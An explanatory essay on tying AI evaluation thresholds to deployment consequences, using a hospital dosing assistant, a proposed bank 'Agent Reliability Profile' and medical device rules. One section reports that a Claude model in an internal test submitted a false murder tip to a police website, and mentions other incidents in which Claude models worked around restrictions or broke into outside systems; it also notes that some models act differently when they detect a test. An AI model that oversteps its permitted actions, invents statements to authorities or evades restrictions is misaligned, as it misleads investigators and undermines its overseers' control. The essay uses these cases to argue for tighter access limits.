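# Setting AI evaluation thresholds by the consequences of deployment

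## What an evaluation score says and what a deployment decision needs

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks, grades its responses and reports a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Hospitals, banks and regulators then rely on them to decide where the model may be used and what it may do there, which are questions outside the test. A threshold is a score level, chosen in advance, at which a use may go ahead, must stop or needs more safeguards.

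The same model can suggest a drug dose to a pharmacist or set the pump that delivers it. Medical device regulators, safety engineers and AI companies have each had to decide whether the same evidence is enough for both kinds of job, and they have not all reached the same answer.

### How a capability score comes about

A capability score measures how much of a set of test tasks a model completes, usually by averaging its marks across the tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how evaluators produce one. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators first decide what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They pick test items, each a single question or problem, and write a protocol that covers the wording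 of the prompts, the model's settings and the number of attempts at each item. Then they run the model and grade its answers. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key. For open-ended answers, a grader, often another language model, uses a rubric with explicit criteria for each level of marks.

Choices made in designing and running an evaluation affect the score. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. A model whose training data included the test questions may do better on them than on new ones, and some models behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A score of 99% therefore describes a model's performance under a particular protocol, and the Network asks evaluators to keep the protocol as close as they can to the conditions of real use. Its guide does not cover how to interpret the results.

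Which performance to measure also depends on the decision. Evaluators testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon need to measure its best performance, because a determined attacker will keep adjusting the prompt. A hospital deciding whether to use the model on a ward needs to know how it performs on an ordinary night, with ordinary staff typing the prompts. The same model can therefore get two different but valid scores on the same tasks.

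### What the average leaves out

Suppose a model scores 99% on 1,000 test cases. It might answer 990 cases correctly on every attempt and the other ten wrongly on every attempt. Or it might have a 1% chance of error on each case, so that the errors tend to fall on different cases each time. The variance of a single graded answer is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, either way. If the failures are fixed, all of that variance comes from differences between cases, whereas if they are scattered, it all comes from differences between attempts at the same case.

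A hospital would handle these two models differently. If the same ten cases always fail, staff can look for what they have in common (perhaps they are all children on dialysis) and stop using the model for such patients, but asking the model a second time won't help. If the failures are scattered, there is no group of patients to exclude, but asking twice and comparing the answers would expose nearly every error, as long as the two attempts fail independently.

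Real results fall between these extremes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of work at the American standards institute, splits the variance this way for a group of language models. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other with questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Results on the table problems were more consistent for each question, but varied more from question to question, than results on the logic problems.

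NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. The hospital needs the estimate for the wider population because none of its patients were in the test, and that estimate is useful only to the extent that its patients resemble the test cases.

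The same gap appears among AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents with the same average accuracy may still differ widely in how consistent their results are from run to run. In its small sample, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, which gives some support to the hope that better models will solve the problem. But agents with the same average can still differ in consistency at any accuracy below 100%, even at 99%.

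*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available chatbots by asking them for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. Each investigator also gave the same prompts to one chatbot three times, in a fresh browser session each time. Sometimes the recommended daily dose stayed the same, but in the worst case the highest was eleven times the lowest. Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity had the same average agreement with the published literature, 69.3%, and repeated their answers equally often, yet the daily dose varied by an average of 126% for Copilot and 263% for Perplexity. Three cases and a few repeats are weak evidence for ranking products, and the free models of mid-2025 are well behind current ones. But the study shows that a doctor can infer little from an agreement rate about a chatbot's next answer to the same question.

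Failures also differ in severity, but a model that chooses a slightly awkward dosing interval gets the same zero as one that chooses a toxic dose. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that grades harm directly. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions in 100 cases based on doctors' real requests for specialist advice, marking both the harm of doing the wrong thing and the harm of leaving out the right one. Although language models had by then saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, their advice on the new benchmark had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

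Those rates apply if someone follows the advice as though it were complete, and the automated grader was strict about steps that an answer implied but didn't state. A doctor who treats the answer as suggestions would fill some of the gaps. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than any model's. Still, the rates differ more than eightfold between systems, and a knowledge test would not have revealed that difference. Wu and colleagues call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and focus instead on the frequency, severity and type of a model's harmful errors.

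The information that a deployment decision needs and an evaluation score lacks is usually called reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses the word to cover how consistently and predictably a system behaves across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are.

### One dosing assistant, three deployments

An assistant that works out drug doses in an intensive care unit might handle 10,000 cases a year and be wrong in 1% of them. Suppose 5% of those errors would seriously harm a patient if carried out. These figures are invented, but the 5% is plausible. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, judges rated 17 of 203 errors in giving medicines, or 8.4%, as potentially severe.

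A deployment is a model together with its tools, permissions, users, setting and safeguards. The hospital is considering three of them for this assistant.

- In deployment A the assistant prepares an order, and an attentive pharmacist checks each dose before it goes ahead.
- In deployment B the screen and the approval button are the same, but the pharmacist is busy, has seen the assistant be right many times over, and approves almost by reflex.
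- In deployment C the assistant sets the infusion pump itself.

Deployment C has a partial precedent. Researchers have tested closed-loop systems that adjust the flow of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, without waiting for a nurse or doctor. The review *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* found that these systems kept blood pressure within its target range better than manual adjustment did, but all the evidence for this came from surgery. The review's one intensive-care study dealt with weaning patients off the drugs. The review found no significant difference in adverse events or length of stay in intensive care. These systems also have a much narrower job than the imagined assistant, since they adjust one kind of drug to reach one measured target.

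In an advisory deployment, a person decides whether the system's output takes effect, while in an acting deployment the output takes effect without a person approving it first. Nominally, A and B are advisory and C is acting, but B is hard to place in practice because advising and acting are the ends of a range.

Several schemes divide agent autonomy into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines them by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers. At T0, the system only reads or suggests. At T2, it carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves every action that matters. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. At T4, it acts within fixed limits without real-time approval.

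Hsu and colleagues wrote their tiers for banks, but their rule for telling T2 from T3, which uses the approval log, fits the hospital well. If reviewers take time, make edits and sometimes reject a proposal, the deployment is T2. If they consistently accept proposals by reflex, it is T3, whatever the software's settings require. Deployment A would qualify as T2, but deployment B would not. Deployment C could count as T4, but only if software blocks doses outside set limits and the pump has a tested safe state to fall back on. If the limits and fallback were not specified, it would get no tier.

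The hospital can move from A to C without any change to the model, and the capability score stays at 99% throughout. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something a designer can set separately from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. Autonomy can also increase without any gain in capability. An administrator could remove the approval step in an afternoon, and a shift from A to B can happen through habit alone, without anyone deciding on it.

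A score of "99% correct" alone can't justify all three deployments, because it only describes what the assistant proposes. What reaches the patient also depends on the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that a human reviewer notices and stops. The catch rate may be high in A and close to zero in B, and C has no reviewer. Testing the model alone can't measure this rate, because it depends on the pharmacist, the workload and the design of the screen. *READY or Not* (2026) uses a clinical benchmark to try out a method for approving deployments. It therefore measures how much human review is needed to meet a given reliability target, and whether systems that perform similarly on their own differ in value once deployed.

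The hospital also has to decide how much harm to patients it will accept, and a better benchmark would not make that judgment easier.

### Where to put the threshold

Three kinds of threshold are in use, and each applies to something different. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

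A usage threshold is a level of reliance on a model, or of access given to it, that calls for more safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. That threshold combines usage with ability, because the systems must also have some capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge.

A risk threshold is the highest likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Aviation regulators set one when they choose an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

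The dosing assistant example gives a strong reason to set a separate threshold for each deployment. The assistant's score is the same in all three deployments, so a hospital with only one cut-off must either set it high enough for an unattended pump, and so forbid a pharmacist's aid that might do a lot of good, or set it low enough for the aid and allow the pump as well. Hsu and colleagues accordingly make their claim of reliability about the deployed system and treat the vendor's assessment of the product as, at most, useful evidence for that claim. Rabanser and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable operating on its own.

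But a threshold on the deployment only works if somebody describes the deployment and submits it for approval. A hospital will do that, unlike a person who wants help with a pathogen or a thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it run. The developer of a general-purpose model, one released for many uses not fixed in advance, has to decide on release before most of the deployments exist. For harms of this kind, evaluators should ask what a determined person could get the model to do. This is the argument that some thresholds must apply to the model itself.

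A model's abilities are also easier to estimate than its risk, at least for now. The Frontier Model Forum explains that aviation has historical data and well-understood ways of failing, while AI developers have little of either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that capabilities are easier to evaluate, but calls them an imperfect proxy for risk. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

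Few people would want to approve the infusion pump based on a pathogen test, or to control pathogen instructions one deployment at a time. Cases where a general-purpose model is put to a specific high-stakes use are harder. For example, a hospital may buy a model that has passed every test its developer set and connect it to a pump the developer has never heard of.

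## Describing the deployment and what would void its approval

Before a hospital can decide whether its dosing assistant is reliable enough, it has to describe the assistant. Naming the model isn't enough, because deployments A, B and C all run the same one. Hsu and colleagues have proposed a standard format for this description, called the Agent Reliability Profile. It is a short document in which a bank states what one deployed agent may do, under what conditions, and what evidence the bank has that the agent stays within those limits. Hsu works at MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, and was formerly acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks. In April 2026 the American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing the risks of models, leaving a gap that the proposal could fill.

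A Profile covers one configuration: the model version, the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools), the tools, the login credentials, the operating environment and a named owner who is responsible for all of it. If one department gives a product read-only access to a test system and another gives it full access to live accounts, the bank needs two Profiles.

### What goes into a Profile

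The bank describes the deployment along four axes: autonomy, operating domain, permitted actions and containment.

The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4, with deployment A at T2 and deployment B at T3. T1 is a tool that a person calls up for each step, such as drafting a single email. The tier also determines what happens when the system can't continue. At T1 and T2 a person is involved throughout. At T3 a person steps in when the system asks. Hsu and colleagues think the risk lies in that handoff, because people who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged. At T4 the system falls back to a safe state that engineers have designed and tested, so a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose supervisor has stopped paying attention. If nobody has specified the limits or the fallback, the deployment is classed as U (unprofiled), and the bank must fix it, suspend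 it or formally accept a high risk.

The operating domain is the use case together with its data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues take the idea from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the driving conditions. They list 52 candidate uses in finance and expect the list to grow. The agent should also detect when it has left its domain. A market research agent, for instance, should refuse to help with a margin call.

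For actions, they propose twelve classes.

| Class | What the agent does | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reads or retrieves information | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyses or computes | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Drafts something for a person | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommends or routes | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Writes to internal records | Reversible |
| A6 | Commits internally, such as closing a case | Semi-reversible |
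| A7 | Communicates with outsiders | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transacts within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Moves funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | Files with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Changes access rights or infrastructure | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 | Delegates to other agents or creates them | Amplifies what the agent can do |

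The classes are only roughly ordered by reversibility. Blocking a card is easier to undo than sending a letter, and A12 comes last because an agent that can create other agents can extend its own reach. None of the classes covers giving a patient a drug. That is about as hard to reverse as a wire transfer, so deployment C would belong near A9, but clinicians would have to write their own list. Hsu and colleagues accept that other fields would need their own experts to adapt the details.

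Containment has several layers. The model can write out a plan before acting and flag steps that it can't reverse. The tools can have minimal credentials and caps on transaction size. The harness can hold an action until someone approves it, and log every tool call. The environment can keep the agent away from live systems or roll back its changes. Systems with several agents need a further layer to govern what the agents may pass to one another, and platforms where staff build agents need one for registering and updating those agents. The catalogue has 55 controls. Hsu and colleagues want testers to test the layers together, because different layers catch different failures. In deployment C, an instruction to avoid high doses would sit in the model layer, and a hard cap in the pump's software would sit in the tool layer. The cap would still work if the assistant ignored the instruction.

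### The formal claim, and why floors override averages

For a deployment $D$, the scope of the Profile is

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

where $T$ is the autonomy tier, $O$ the operating domain, $A^+$ and $A^-$ the sets of permitted and prohibited actions, and $C$ the containment. The Profile the bank issues is

$$P(D) = \{S(D), E, F, V, I\}$$

where $E$ is the evidence and where it came from, $F$ the floors, $V$ the conditions under which the Profile stays valid, and $I$ the identity of the issuer and of the deployment, with signatures.

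A floor is a condition the system either passes or fails, and good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure. An average can't replace a floor because it can improve while serious errors increase. The dosing assistant makes 100 errors a year in 10,000 cases, five of them serious. If a new version made only 50 errors but ten were serious, its score would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and a hospital that looked only at the average would install it even though it doubled the number of dangerous doses.

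Floors also have a weakness, because passing one means only that testers saw no failure in the runs they did. If the floor is "no seriously harmful dose", the original assistant, with its five serious errors in 10,000 cases, would pass a test of 1,000 cases about 61% of the time and a test of 10,000 cases less than 1% of the time. Whether it passes depends largely on how many cases the hospital tests. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many repeated runs a test needs. Floors work better for actions that software can block outright.

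The Profile also shows how strong the evidence is on each axis. At Level 1 the bank has only compiled its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it has run tests, and at Level 3 an independent assessor has run them. The headline level is the lowest level on any of the four axes, so a bank that hires an assessor to test its tools but only asserts its autonomy tier gets Level 1.

### A Profile worked through

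One of the paper's examples is an agent that helps a bank look for money laundering. Monitoring software flags suspicious transactions, and an analyst decides what to do about each alert. The agent reviews an alert, recommends an outcome, and explains why.

- $T$ is T2, since an analyst approves before any case gets its outcome.
- $O$ is alerts about retail customers that suggest structuring (splitting up payments to avoid attention) or the rapid movement of funds.
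- $A^+$ contains A1 to A4: the agent may read case data, analyse it, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome.
- $A^-$ rules out filing with a regulator, closing a case, notifying a customer, freezing an account, contacting a third party and sharing customer data outside the case.
- $C$ consists of the analyst's approval, read-only access to customer data and a record that preserves the evidence.
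- $F$ requires that the agent never attempt a prohibited outcome, filing or customer contact, and never make up a fact in a narrative. It must also recognise the edge of its domain often enough to meet a mandatory threshold, and the bank must verify how it handles customer data.
- $V$ is one month, or until any material change to the model, the tools, the types of laundering covered or the containment.

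The bank also has to state that the claim does not cover other jurisdictions, looser containment, or other kinds of cases, such as terrorist financing and sanctions evasion.

Suppose the agent gives the right recommendation on 99 of 100 alerts but invents a transaction in one of its narratives. It fails a floor, and the bank can't issue the Profile. If an alert about sanctions evasion enters the queue by mistake and the agent handles it perfectly, the claim about its domain still fails, because the agent should have stopped. If its login would let it close cases, the claim about its actions fails even if it has never closed one. And if the analysts approve everything within seconds, the claim to T2 fails, however good the recommendations are.

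A benchmark would count the sanctions case as a success and wouldn't register the login or the analysts at all.

### Read-only agents and one-click transfers

Hsu and colleagues conclude from the action classes that, on the action axis alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The agent can't change anything, while the assistant is one click away from an irreversible payment, and the user may click by reflex. Most people would still worry more about the agent, because nobody is watching it.

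In the paper's table, drafting something for a person is A3 and fully reversible, only two steps above reading. The large difference in risk appears only if the bank counts what happens after someone clicks to approve the draft. We think it should, at least where the approval is a formality. In deployment A, the assistant's order is a draft, and the pharmacist treats it as one. In deployment B, the draft is in effect the order, and the hospital should classify it that way.

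The classes rate agents "on the action axis alone", so they leave out leaks and thefts of data through security flaws. Hsu and colleagues add that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. Even looking something up can cause a leak. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends personal information to an outside search service. An agent can also do harm by failing to report something. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, and an agent that only reads charts to look for overdoses could hurt a patient by missing one.

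### What simpler schemes misplace

Describing a deployment on four axes takes a lot of paperwork, and a hospital might prefer a shorter method. Syed and colleagues use four risk tiers based on the likely consequences of failure. Their examples are healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems for Critical; code deployment and the management of financial accounts for High; scheduling and research assistance for Moderate; and information retrieval and human-reviewed drafting for Low.

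If sector or task determines the tier, a hospital chatbot that tells visitors where to park is both Critical, because it belongs to healthcare, and Low, because it retrieves information. Deployment B has the same problem with more at stake. It is healthcare, but on paper it is also human-reviewed drafting, so an administrator in a hurry could call it Low. The consequences of failure are the right basis for tiers and would place both systems correctly.

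Sorting by autonomy alone produces a different error. An agent that summarises new journal articles for the staff overnight, without anyone's approval, would rank above deployment B, where a pharmacist nominally approves every dose.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its domain and its declared use, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer therefore can't get a frontier model into a lower tier by calling it educational. The rule suits their purpose, which is to decide who may obtain a system, because the worst the system could do matters more for that decision than what one buyer has connected it to. But a hospital that used the rule for its own deployments would have to put a top model in the highest tier even if it only searched the canteen menu.

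### A small model and a police tip form

On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places the model in the company's "small, fast model class". According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named there.

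The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It never reached the homicide investigators, and officials did not explain why it had been marked that way. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, ten weeks after it happened, and told the police on October 7. They called the delay unacceptable.

Almost any current language model could have written that tip, but this one could also send it. A far stronger model with a browser that could only read pages could not have submitted it. Under the Profile, submitting the form was external communication, class A7. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but ABC News quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Because a list of prohibitions permits whatever its writers didn't think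 of, a Profile also needs a list of permitted actions, and its claim fails if the agent's access goes beyond them.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said most of the incidents it disclosed that week happened because Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits the Philadelphia incident badly, since the instructions didn't forbid the form.

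The model's capability still matters. A model with better judgment might have seen that it shouldn't use a murder inquiry to practise filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the incidents it describes as much less severe than those the company had disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. A weaker model with the same internet connection might have lacked the skill to break in.

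But access is the easier of the two to control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that people don't yet understand well enough how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control, and should work on what surrounds the model instead. They recommend that a deployer ask whether the task needs each of the system's means of affecting the world, consider everything the system could do with each one, and grant the fewest permissions the task requires. An exercise in using websites may well require the system to fill in forms, but it could do so on copies of the pages rather than on live sites. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

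### What ends an approval

If an approval applies to a configuration, it should lapse when the configuration changes. Each Profile therefore carries an invalidation list, which separates the changes that void it from those that call for partial retesting and those that are cosmetic. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily void a Profile after any of these:

- a move into a new operating domain
- a new class of action with higher consequences
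- the removal of a critical control
- new access, or a new owner
- new paths by which agents can delegate to one another
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

Connecting the dosing assistant to the pump would add a far more consequential kind of action and void the approval for deployment A. Partial retesting might be enough if the hospital adds a feed of laboratory results, because the assistant would still only read and recommend. Hsu and colleagues list the question of which changes need a full evaluation among their open research questions.

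Giving the assistant wider credentials would void the approval even if it never uses them. A technician might give it an administrator's login to work around a fault and forget to change it back. The assistant's behaviour would look the same, but the hospital's statement of what the assistant can do would be false.

Model updates are hard to manage because the vendor chooses the date and usually presents the new version as an improvement. Even if it is better on average, it may make errors on different patients, and tests of the old version can't show whether it does. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor updates the model behind a bank's payments agent. The change matches an entry on the invalidation list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the committee responsible sees the suspension in its inventory the same day. A hospital that did this for every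 minor update would spend much of its time retesting, which is one reason medical device regulators let manufacturers get some planned changes approved in advance.

Someone may also remove a safeguard for a good reason, say by lifting the pump's dose cap for one unusual patient. If the cap stays off afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

The hardest of these changes to catch is a gradual shift from advising to acting, as when habit turns deployment A into deployment B. The invalidation list has no entry for it. The claim to T2 fails once the approval log shows reflexive acceptance, but somebody has to read the log, or plant wrong doses to see whether the pharmacists catch them. An expiry date helps because it forces a review even when nothing has obviously happened. Both of the paper's worked examples last a month at most, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that a Profile could also lapse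 automatically after a set number of days unless the bank renewed it.

### Limits of the Profile

The paper is a working draft from September 2026, circulated for comment, and the Profile has no track record. The first planned step is to test whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. The paper predicts that banks and vendors will prefer flattering classifications, and it doesn't settle who would qualify as an independent assessor.

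Platforms on which employees build their own agents don't fit the format. At the bank BNY, 20,000 people are building agents on one such platform, and at the payments company Stripe a single agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools. Agents are added and removed over time, and each session may use different tools, so one Profile for the whole platform would be too broad to be meaningful. Hsu and colleagues instead propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling for every agent. Software prevents any agent from taking an action outside a given set, reaching data outside its authorised context, or exceeding a given autonomy tier without passing a stated gate. Each agent then has its own Profile, which relies on the baseline. This saves a lot of work, but a single breach of the ceiling voids every Profile on the platform, and nobody has yet worked out how to test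 such a ceiling at scale. The baseline also covers only containment, not how well each agent does its job. Institutions with old systems may be unable to list the tools an agent can reach, and Hsu and colleagues would scrutinise those deployments closely whatever tier they claim.

The Profile's most important limit is that it deliberately leaves the choice of safeguards to the institution and its regulators. It records their choice and tests whether the safeguards are real. Singapore's monetary authority is more prescriptive about the controls that check an agent's actions as it runs. The Profile's worked examples call for boundary detection above a "mandatory threshold" but don't give a number. A bank could therefore hold an accurate Profile, with every test passed, for a deployment it should never have approved. With a Profile for deployment C, the hospital would know what the assistant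 can do to the pump and which dose caps are on, but it would still have to decide whether five serious errors a year are too many.

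## Ranking consequences: how medical device rules do it

Medical device regulators rank each product by how much harm it could do if it failed in its intended use, and higher-ranked products are checked more closely. They don't start from an acceptable number of bad doses either. A rank like this is a consequence tier, which depends on how bad a failure would be and determines how much evidence the maker has to produce.

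In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, drew up a common ranking for software in a document known as N12. The Saudi Food and Drug Authority's *Guidance on Software as a Medical Device* (2018) reprints N12 with its companion texts. N12 has no legal force, and the forum warned that more work was needed before anyone could regulate with it. The European Commission is now trying to write N12's table into law.

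### Three situations and three roles

Under N12, the maker describes what the software is for, and two parts of that description determine the category. One is the patient's situation:

- A situation is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline.
- It is serious if treatment matters for avoiding irreversible harm but usually isn't urgent, so the user has a chance to notice a bad recommendation.
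- It is non-serious if the disease is slow and predictable and needs only minor treatment.

The other is the software's role. Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to action immediately or soon, for example through a connected device that delivers therapy. It drives clinical management if it aids treatment or diagnosis, including by supporting the safe use of a medicine, or if it guides the next step. It informs clinical management if it only sets out options or gathers information and leads to no immediate action.

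| What the software does | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. Software for use in several situations takes the highest category that any of them would give it.

Two of the forum's examples show how the software's role affects its category. Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, while software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, giving a doctor one of several things to consider, is in category III.

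Two other examples are closer to the dosing assistant. A program that plans radiation treatment for a tumour is in category III, because it aids treatment of a critical condition. A program that works out a diabetic's insulin dose before a meal is in category II, because the forum regards the condition as serious but not normally urgent. The insulin program's category is debatable. According to a note in N12, software that lay people use in a serious situation without professional support should count as software for a critical one. A diabetic may well use the program at home without such support, which would move it to category III.

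The dosing assistant in deployment A supports the safe use of drugs in intensive care, so it drives management in a critical situation and belongs in category III. Deployment B is also in category III because the stated purpose is the same, a pharmacist still approves each dose, and the table has no column for whether the pharmacist reads the dose before approving it. In deployment C, the assistant delivers the treatment through a connected device, which would put it in category IV.

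Strictly, N12 doesn't cover deployment C. It applies only to software that isn't part of a hardware device, and the forum lists software that controls the pumping of medication in an infusion pump as an example of what it excludes. It does cover software that supplies settings to another device, such as software that plans radiation treatment. Deployment C's Category IV rating would therefore apply only if regulators extended the table to the pump.

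### What a higher category requires

One might expect a longer list of tests for each higher category. The forum's 2017 document on clinical evaluation, N41, instead requires every maker to show the same three things:

- The output has a valid link to the patient's condition. For the assistant, this means that the right dose really does depend on the factors it uses, such as weight and kidney function.
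- The software processes its inputs correctly and gives accurate, reliable results.
- In the intended patients and the intended use, people who rely on the software get clinically meaningful results.

For the last of these, the maker can report measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases the software detects) or the number needed to harm (the number of patients treated for each one the treatment harms).

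The categories differ mainly in who checks the evidence. In categories I and II, the maker may be able to vouch for its own evidence, if national law allows. In categories III and IV, the forum considers independent review "more important". The reviewer can be a regulator, an outside expert or a journal's editorial board. It can also be someone at the company who has no conflict of interest and had no significant part in developing the software.

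The forum therefore draws its line between categories II and III, and deployments A and C are both above it. The forum wants evaluations to be deeper when the risk is higher, but it doesn't say how much deeper, so a maker moving from A to C would learn only that it should evaluate more deeply.

### What the forum added in 2025

In January 2025 the IMDRF published a supplement, N81, titled *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*. It leaves N12's table in place and adds no categories, but its scope is wider. It covers all medical device software, including software inside hardware, so it applies to deployment C.

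Most of it is a list of features that a maker should consider describing, such as who will use the software, where, at what point in the patient's care, how well users can follow its reasoning and how it will change. One feature is autonomy, which has four grades. With non-autonomous software, a user considers the output before deciding. Supervised software acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone in some cases and refers the others to a person, and autonomous software acts alone in all cases. Deployment A is non-autonomous, and so, at least formally, is Deployment B. Deployment C is autonomous, or supervised if a nurse watches the pump.

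The forum works through an example of conditional autonomy, a program that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. Doctors review every patient above the program's threshold but never hear about the patients below it, so nobody can catch a missed case.

Several questions in N81 come close to capturing the difference between deployments A and B: whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output, whether frequent alerts could wear the user down, and whether the software is a single point of failure. A maker who answered them honestly for B would have to report a problem. But the questions are optional, and the forum doesn't want anyone to treat them as a checklist.

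Risk managers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. N81 reports no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests that it can help to set this probability to 1 and estimate the rest of the chain of events leading to harm from other factors. For the dosing assistant, the hospital would assume the dose is wrong, then estimate how likely it is to reach the patient and what harm it would do.

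This is a cautious way to rank devices, and it stops a maker from getting a lower category by claiming an optimistic failure rate. But it also leaves out the assistant's 1% error rate, so an assistant that was wrong in 10% of cases would rank no higher.

### Rule 11 in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation attaches legal duties to its classes, which run from I through IIa and IIb to III. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, sets out what each class involves. Makers certify class I devices themselves. Devices in the higher classes need a notified body, an organisation designated by a government to assess devices. The class also affects how often the notified body samples the technical files and how often the maker reports to the authorities. Class III devices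 need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

Rule 11 assigns software to these classes. In the current text, which the consultancy Johner Institute quotes, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible decline, and in IIb if the decision could cause serious decline or lead to surgery. A wrong dose in intensive care can kill, so on the wording alone deployments A and B would both be class III. The EU's guidance combines the rule with N12's three roles, which would lower both deployments to IIb.

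Other rules also apply to Deployment C. Software that drives a hardware device is in at least the same class as that device. Under Rule 22, therapeutic software is in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. An assistant that read the patient's blood pressure and adjusted the pump would probably fit that description.

Companies have long complained that Rule 11 leaves hardly any software in class I. In December 2025 the Commission put forward a rewritten version as part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Software would start in class I and move up as follows:

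- to class III for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible decline
- to class IIb for a serious situation with a risk of serious decline or surgery, or if it drives management in a critical situation
- to class IIa for a non-serious situation, if it drives management in a serious one, or if it informs management in a critical or serious one.

This restates N12's table in sentences, and on the natural reading deployments A and B would be class IIb. But the wording is flawed because the first line doesn't mention the software's role, so it could cover everything meant for a critical situation. Since the highest class applies when several lines fit, A and B would then be in class III along with C, and the distinction between driving and treating would make no difference in intensive care. COCIR makes the same kind of argument about the last line, which seems to put all software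 for non-serious situations in IIa and leave nothing in class I.

The Commission seems aware of the difficulty. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer there, called it "very complicated" to put a matrix into legal language and invited suggestions (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

Lawyers disagree about how the draft would classify software. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for certain devices, including software, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The Commission presumably intended the first result, but the draft's wording better supports the second.

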